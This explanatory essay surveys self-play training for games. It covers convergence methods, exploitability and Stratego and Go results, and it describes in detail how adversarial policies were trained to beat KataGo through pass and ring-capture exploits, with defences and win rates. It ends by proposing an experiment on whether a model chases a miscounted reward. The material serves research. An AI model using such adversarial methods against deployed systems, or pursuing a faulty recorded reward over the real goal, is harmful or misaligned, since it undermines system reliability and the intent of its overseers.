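The matcher's slope with respect to x is y, and the mismatcher's slope with respect to y is −x. If both follow their slopes in tiny steps, x changes at rate y and y at rate −x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With steps of size η, each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so they spiral outwards, as in the disc game.

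Each player responds correctly to the other's current strategy, but that strategy has changed by the time the response takes effect. Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods in games with hidden information generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. Some methods that always pick the action with the highest estimated value do even worse, because they can't randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, such a policy loses every game to an opponent that plays the best response to it.

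### Averaging over time

Over one full circle, x and y both average zero, so each player's average strategy is a 50/50 mix of the two actions, even though their current strategies never converge.

A more general result uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per round by using the best single strategy throughout. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes it as well known that if both players' regret shrinks to zero in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The argument is as follows:

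1. Let u be player 1's average return over all the rounds, and let the two players' regrets be ε₁ and ε₂.
2. By the definition of regret, no strategy earns player 1 more than u + ε₁ against player 2's average strategy.
3. For the same reason, no strategy of player 2 holds player 1's average strategy below u − ε₂.
4. The best opponents of the two average strategies therefore gain at most ε₁ + ε₂ between them, which shrinks to zero.

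In fictitious play, the players' average strategies converge. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way to solve poker-like games, reduces regret separately at every decision. According to *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), plain gradient descent has no convergence guarantee, even for its average strategies.

To play the average strategy, a program picks one old version of its network at random before each game and uses it until the end, which requires storing every old version. Neural fictitious self-play, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), instead trains a second network to imitate the average. It reliably reached approximate equilibria in a small poker game.

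Another shortcut is to average the policy's weights. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for an online strategy game with plain policy gradients. A running average of its weights consistently played better than the latest weights. But averaging weights isn't the same as averaging strategies, so the theorem doesn't apply.

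### Damping the cycle

Other methods make the latest strategy converge, so the program can keep its final weights. Optimistic gradient methods double the latest gradient and subtract the previous one, which in effect predicts how the opponent's strategy will change. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) cites a proof that these methods converge in games with a payoff table when the players know their exact gradients.

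Another remedy, regularisation, pulls each strategy towards a reference strategy. If the reference in matching pennies is a fair coin and the pull has strength c, then x changes at rate y − cx and y at rate −x − cy. The squared distance from equilibrium changes at rate −2c(x² + y²), so the strategies spiral in towards equilibrium instead of circling it.

#### A fixed reference

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, study a method of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. Each new strategy balances earning a high return against staying near both the reference and the previous strategy. They prove that the latest strategy converges exponentially fast if the steps are small enough relative to the strength of the pull toward the reference. Without that pull, ordinary gradient steps cycle or diverge at any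 step size.

The strategies converge to a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference. At equilibrium in the uneven version of matching pennies described earlier, the matcher shows heads 33% of the time and the mismatcher 67%. With a fair coin as the reference and a pull toward it of strength 1, the two players settle at 31% and 53%. Reducing the strength to 0.2 moves them closer to the equilibrium, at 31% and 64%, but provides less damping.

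Training for Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego, starts with a strong pull and large updates and gradually reduces both. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that it beat the most successful human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Only the human player could adapt to his opponent's play between games.

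#### DeepNash's moving reference

DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, removes the compromise by moving the reference. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call the method regularised Nash dynamics. It repeats three steps:

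1. Change the reward to r − η log(π/π_ref) + η log(π′/π′_ref). Here π is the probability of the player's own action, π′ that of the opponent's, and η the strength of the pull. A player pays for choosing an action more often than its reference does, and the opponent receives the payment, so the game stays zero-sum.
2. Train on this changed game until the strategies settle.
3. Use the settled strategies as the new references.

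In Perolat and colleagues' matching pennies example, both references start at 99.9% heads and η is 0.2. They give the first result, and the later rows follow from the same formula.

| Round | Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting references | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

At the equilibrium, the strategy and the reference are the same, so the pull toward the reference disappears. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that the sequence converges to an exact equilibrium in games of this kind.

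Savcı (2026) found in *GARIP* that a reference that is too old can pull a neural network back to an easily beaten policy. This happened in 10 of 40 runs when the reference was a snapshot replaced every 200 updates, and in none when it was a running average with the same average age.

### Keeping a population of opponents

A program can also escape a cycle by keeping its earlier strategies. The double oracle method maintains a population of strategies, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, and adds a best response to that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper, then scissors. Ordinary self-play would then go back to rock, but the double oracle method now plays each with probability one third, and no strategy can beat that mixture.

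Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three population methods on two games about dividing limited resources. All three clearly beat self-play's final policy. When self-play also kept all its earlier versions, it still came last in one game but slightly outperformed two of the three methods in the other. At least in that game, keeping old opponents may matter more than choosing among them carefully.

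These methods produce a mixture of policies rather than a single set of weights. They also require a lot of computation, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, because finding each best response means solving a full reinforcement learning problem. AlphaStar's league applied a related approach at large scale.

### Which guarantees survive with neural networks?

The proofs mostly concern games small enough for a program to store a separate strategy for every situation.

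| Method | Proved for small games | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient self-play | Can circle or diverge | No guarantee |
| Fictitious play and regret minimisation | The average strategy reaches equilibrium | Tested, not proved |
| Magnetic mirror descent | The latest strategy reaches a compromise near equilibrium | Tested, not proved |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | The latest strategy reaches equilibrium | Tested, not proved |
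| Double oracle | The mixture reaches equilibrium | Depends on finding true best responses |

A network can't adjust its play in one situation without affecting others, and it learns from noisy samples. DeepNash also trains for a fixed number of steps in each round, so its strategies only approximately settle before the reference policy changes. Perolat and colleagues then adjust the trained policy to remove unlikely moves that are usually mistakes. Their evidence that the whole system works is that it won 84% of 50 ranked games against strong human players. They couldn't check directly how close it was to equilibrium, because finding the best response in Stratego takes too much computation.

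The size of the game is a further obstacle. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. Theorists consider this fast, but it is still impractical for Stratego, whose game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ positions. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) combines such methods with a network that learns to simulate the game, but the guarantees carry over only if the simulation is ideal.

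Still, ordinary methods may be more reliable than their lack of proofs suggests. Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO, which trained OpenAI Five, closely resembles magnetic mirror descent, because it limits the size of each update and programmers usually add a reward for randomness, which pulls the policy towards a uniform strategy.

### Both seats, neither or one

To judge whether a policy serves a side's interest, we should compare its worst-case return on that side with the side's value in the game, not with zero. The two sides' values add up to zero, so one policy can guarantee each side its value even though their interests are opposed.

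The trained policy serves both sides if neither side's payoff falls far short of the game's value for that side. Training can achieve this if the policy can tell which side it is playing wherever the two need different play, and if either the game's strategies can be ranked by skill or the training method keeps the policy from cycling among strategies.

The trained policy serves neither side if it falls well short of optimal play in both seats. One example is a policy that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Another is the policy that isn't told its role and always shows tails in the uneven version of matching pennies, because the right opponent could beat it every time in either seat.

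**The policy serves only one seat** if it falls short only in the other. This can't happen in a symmetric game if the policy plays the same way in both seats, because its worst case is then the same in each, but it can happen in Kuhn poker. Suppose a policy plays the equilibrium described above in the first seat and plays timidly in the second. The first seat is safe, but a good opponent could take 1/6 of a chip per hand from the second, which should be winning 1/18. Against a copy of itself, the policy scores −1/18 in the first seat and +1/18 in the second, the same as a perfect policy, so self-play results alone wouldn't reveal the weakness.

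## How well do self-play policies protect the side they play?

Self-play policies win most of their games against opponents they didn't train against, including the best human players. But an opponent trained to beat a particular policy can usually defeat it. In Go, researchers trained a player that beats one of the world's strongest programs more than 95% of the time, even though it loses to amateurs. Match results are therefore weak evidence about a policy's worst-case return.

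### Results against outside opponents

#### AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same two-hour time limits as that match. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, running on 4 specialised chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. This score doesn't rule out a small loss rate, because a program that loses 3% of its games would still win 100 in a row about one time in twenty.

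A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same basic design but also used human games and hand-designed inputs, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points above Master's. A gap of that size predicts a win rate of about 87%, close to the 89% in the match, so Elo ratings were a good guide to results between these two programs.

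However, both opponents were versions of AlphaGo, and neither had trained to beat AlphaGo Zero in particular.

#### OpenAI Five

OpenAI looked for weaknesses more directly by letting anyone play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019, starting five days after it beat the world champions 2–0. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently.

OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams. Human players often gave up on losing games, sometimes before the main game had begun, and OpenAI counted these as wins. They make up 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

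The games also used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Teams had only four days to study OpenAI Five. They could not run their own copy and practise against it millions of times, which is roughly what the attackers did in Go.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, to beat it.

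An adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own side of each game. Like KataGo, it chooses moves by tree search. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the program's own network to predict both sides' moves. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looks for moves that work against KataGo, even if a better player would refute them. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

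A new adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones as it improved, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

#### Winning by passing

The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game is over when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and secured a small corner for itself. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points.

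When KataGo played without search, the adversary beat it in 99.9% of games, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

#### Winning by capturing a ring

A second adversary, trained against the protected program, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late.

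The table shows how often this attack won. A visit is one step of KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

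These win rates put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. At 4,096 visits, its average return against the adversary is about −0.95. Nobody knows which colour wins Go under perfect play, but the values of the two colours add up to zero, so a perfect policy that played each colour equally often would average at least 0. If KataGo also played each colour equally often, its exploitability is at least about 0.95 per game, and the maximum is 1.

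Other programs share the weakness, and a human can exploit it too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

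### How can a superhuman policy lose to a weak player?

The adversary beats KataGo without being good at Go in general. Amateurs beat it, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles matter less as players get stronger. KataGo loses to the adversary because it misjudges certain positions. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable player can be beaten, but a perfect Go player wouldn't need to randomise, because both players see the whole board.

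Self-play may not correct these misjudgements because they so rarely affect the result of a training game. If a dangerous ring appears in one self-play game out of 10,000, and the program loses every such game, learning to handle rings would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an adversary that can steer almost every game towards a ring would win almost every game.

Sharing weights can also hide the mistake, because the two copies make the same errors of judgment even though their rewards are opposed. If one copy rates its ring as safe, the other is likely to rate it as safe too, and is therefore unlikely to attack it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe.

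Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, leaving the program with a way of judging groups that fails when they form rings. Their evidence is indirect because they ruled out one other explanation, the type of neural network, but didn't compare self-play with another training method. They also acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

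When KataGo loses in this way, it still chooses moves that it rates as good for its own side, but its ratings are wrong. For most of a lost game, it typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often starts predicting a loss only one move before the capture.

### Can training remove the weakness?

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. This fits the idea that self-play had rarely produced such positions. But after further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

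Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences:

- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to follow a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

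New attacks beat every defence:

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Extra ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More added positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
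| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

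The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and its training stopped making progress. Defending against any single known attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone can find a way to produce them with less computing.

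But even the final program hadn't learned a general way to handle the rings. KataGo had to learn each variation in size, position and the stones inside almost separately, while a human who understood one ring could handle the others about equally well.

### Do other training methods protect a side better?

Both groups of researchers suggest training against a population of opponents or using methods designed to find an equilibrium. AlphaStar's league is the best-known example of the first approach.

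Vinyals and colleagues compared several versions of AlphaStar's training in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. Plain self-play produced a highly rated player, but that player was more likely to lose the ability to beat its earlier versions than one that also trained against past opponents. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating and made the league harder to exploit. The league's benefit was therefore clearer in tests of reliability than in ratings alone, as we would expect if ordinary opponents rarely find a policy's weak points.

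#### Strength without a league

A league may not be necessary to beat strong humans. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for Generals.io, where players can't see most of the map, using only the current weights on both sides. The agent learned from both sides of every game without imitating human games, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. An earlier agent that used human games, extra rewards and a population of opponents reached only the top 25 on the public leaderboard.

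The new agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games overall and 70% of the games against players rated 100 or higher. It also beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

The agent lost about a quarter of the games in the longer match. These losses don't necessarily mean that the human found a weakness, because even an equilibrium policy can lose individual games when information is hidden. We would need to know the agent's worst-case return to tell whether the human had found one.

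#### Measuring the worst case exactly

Rudolph and colleagues calculated worst-case returns for five games with hidden information: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and Hex with hidden moves. The games are small enough for a computer to find the best possible opponent, but each has between 6 million and 27 million situations in which a player may have to act.

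Exploitability here means the best opponent's average return when it plays half its games in each seat. This equals the average of the policy's shortfalls in the two seats. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the policy was safe in the first seat but could lose 1/6 of a chip per hand in the second, where it should have won 1/18. The shortfalls are 0 and 2/9, so the exploitability is 1/9. We couldn't tell from this number alone that only the second seat was vulnerable.

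The researchers compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, with four methods designed for games: neural fictitious self-play, a neural version of double oracle, a method based on regret minimisation, and the regularised Nash dynamics behind DeepNash. They tested each method with 50 combinations of settings per game, running each combination three times. They then ran each method's best five combinations in each game ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

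The ordinary policy-gradient methods did best overall, with little difference between them. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. Double oracle was mostly far behind, although it found an exact equilibrium in some runs of one Hex game. The regret-based method was uncompetitive in every game.

So a method with better theoretical guarantees may protect a side less well within a practical amount of training. This result is a reason for caution about one of the remedies that Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go, which is related to double oracle.

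The study by Rudolph and colleagues doesn't rule out game-based methods as a remedy. Four of its five games are quite similar, and it tested only one method from each game-based family, though several families have dozens of variants. Early tests suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps. The policy-gradient methods also used more randomness than usual, which may explain why earlier studies had found them weaker. Rudolph and colleagues had expected the policy-gradient methods to win, published all their runs so that others could check for bias, and say that they haven't proved their hypothesis.

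#### Stratego

Full-size Stratego is too large for such calculations, so Sokota and colleagues gave a human expert time and a financial incentive to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos. Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, played 20 games against it, spread over three weeks so that he could prepare between games. He knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to his play. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

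Ataraxos won 15 of the 16 games against Niemeijer that weren't draws. If the games were independent and the two players equally strong, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 0.03%. The games weren't independent, though, because Niemeijer could change his approach as he learned more. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

Zhang and colleagues report that the earlier Stratego program DeepNash ranked third among the human players on the Gravon online platform. Ataraxos surpassed this result and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. During a game, it also samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its options against them and adjusts its move probabilities.

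The match is still a much weaker test than the attacks on KataGo. Go players had practiced against KataGo and analyzed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their automated adversaries did. Twenty games against one human, however skilled, could easily miss a similar weakness in Ataraxos.

### Measuring progress in language models

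Researchers who train language models through self-play usually care less about winning the games than about whether the skills transfer to other tasks. A model's score against its training opponent predicts this transfer poorly.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the self-play model's reasoning improved, although it only narrowly outplayed recent versions of itself throughout training. They also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. This model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's. The fixed-opponent model would have looked far more successful if both models had been judged by results against their training opponents.

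Tests against other opponents are more informative but can still mislead. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model's average win rate over six games, three of which weren't part of its training, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. Much of the increase came from a dice game, where its win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. A model trained only on noughts and crosses also reached 97.6% at the dice game, which suggests that the original model had mostly failed to follow the format or the rules. An instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% over the same six games, almost as much as the self-play model.

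The reasoning gains also depended on the starting model. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and a model already trained for reasoning gained 1.4.

#### How much of the gain comes from self-play?

Li and colleagues separated the effect of a model's own self-play from the effect of imitating a stronger model. They first had a larger model play their games against itself, then trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate its written reasoning and moves. This raised the smaller model's average over 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. The smaller model's own self-play then added only 2.4 points, so imitation produced nearly 90% of the total gain.

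The improvement depended on the written reasoning in the training examples. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept only the moves, the average fell to 28.8%, well below where the model had started. Training on the same amount of text from reasoning problems that weren't games gave 60.8%, so games were a slightly better source of examples for this model, but most of the benefit didn't depend on them. For one of the other three models, the non-game problems worked better, by 5.8 points.

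#### When self-play stalls

Self-play can also stop improving a model while its training metrics still look good. In the trading game described earlier, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that the model's average reward and game length both rose, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 opponent collapsed.

In a zero-sum game between copies of one model, the game's payoffs can't raise the average reward. The average probably rose because of an additional reward for writing answers in the required format, which both copies can earn at once. The model was learning to produce valid answers without learning to trade well.

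To detect stalling, the researchers measure how varied the results are:

H = −(1/log 3) × Σ p log p

Here p is the share of games that end in a win, a draw or a loss for the first player. H is 1 if all three results are equally common and 0 if every game ends the same way. If 98% of games are draws and wins and losses make up 1% each, H is about 0.10. In the trading game, H quickly fell almost to zero.

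A low H isn't always a bad sign. Two perfect players at noughts and crosses draw every game, so their H is also 0. The researchers' method also checks whether the average returns have stopped changing, but perfect players meet that condition too, so the method would push them towards unusual results as well. Telling successful learning from stalling requires either a test against outside opponents or a calculation of the best response.

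### Does a policy pursue its return or just play strong moves?

All these studies measure how well policies play or how well their skills transfer. They don't show whose interest a policy pursues, because the moves that raise a side's return are normally also the moves that good players make. Telling the policy that it is on the other side wouldn't show this either, because a policy that had only learned good habits for playing X and for playing O would switch sides just as smoothly as one that pursued each side's return.

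A better experiment would keep the seat the same and change what counts as a win. We could train a language model by self-play on ordinary noughts and crosses, freeze its weights, and then describe new scoring rules in its prompt:

| Scoring rule | A policy that pursues its seat's return | A policy that only plays the usual strong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a row wins | Completes a row | Completes a row |
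| Three in a row loses | Avoids completing a row | Completes a row |
| A draw counts as a win for O | As X, takes risks to avoid a draw | As X, still accepts a draw |

All three versions are zero-sum, and the model should play both seats in each. Training must exclude the new rules, because the model could otherwise learn separate habits for each version.

The experiment would need two controls. First, the researchers should check that the model understands the new rules, for example by asking who wins in a finished position. A model that keeps completing rows may be confused. Second, they should give the same test to the model from before self-play and compare the results. Language models already learn to follow instructions from other training, so adapting to a new rule wouldn't show that self-play had taught the model to pursue its return.

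A further version could test whether a model pursues winning or the recorded reward. The prompt could state that three in a row still wins, but that a fault in the program records a loss for anyone who completes the top row. If completing the top row were the only winning move, a model that pursues winning would play it, while one that pursues the recorded reward would avoid it.

None of the evaluations described above was designed to make these comparisons. Li and colleagues come closest, with 86 rule variants that change which moves are legal, what a move does or who wins. Depending on the variant, the change altered the result in 2% to 100% of otherwise matched games. Li and colleagues also measured win rates on variants kept out of training. But a model can win more often on a new variant because it has adapted to the rule or because its old strategy still works. To tell which, researchers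 would have to look at the positions where the new rule turns the usual best move into a losing one.
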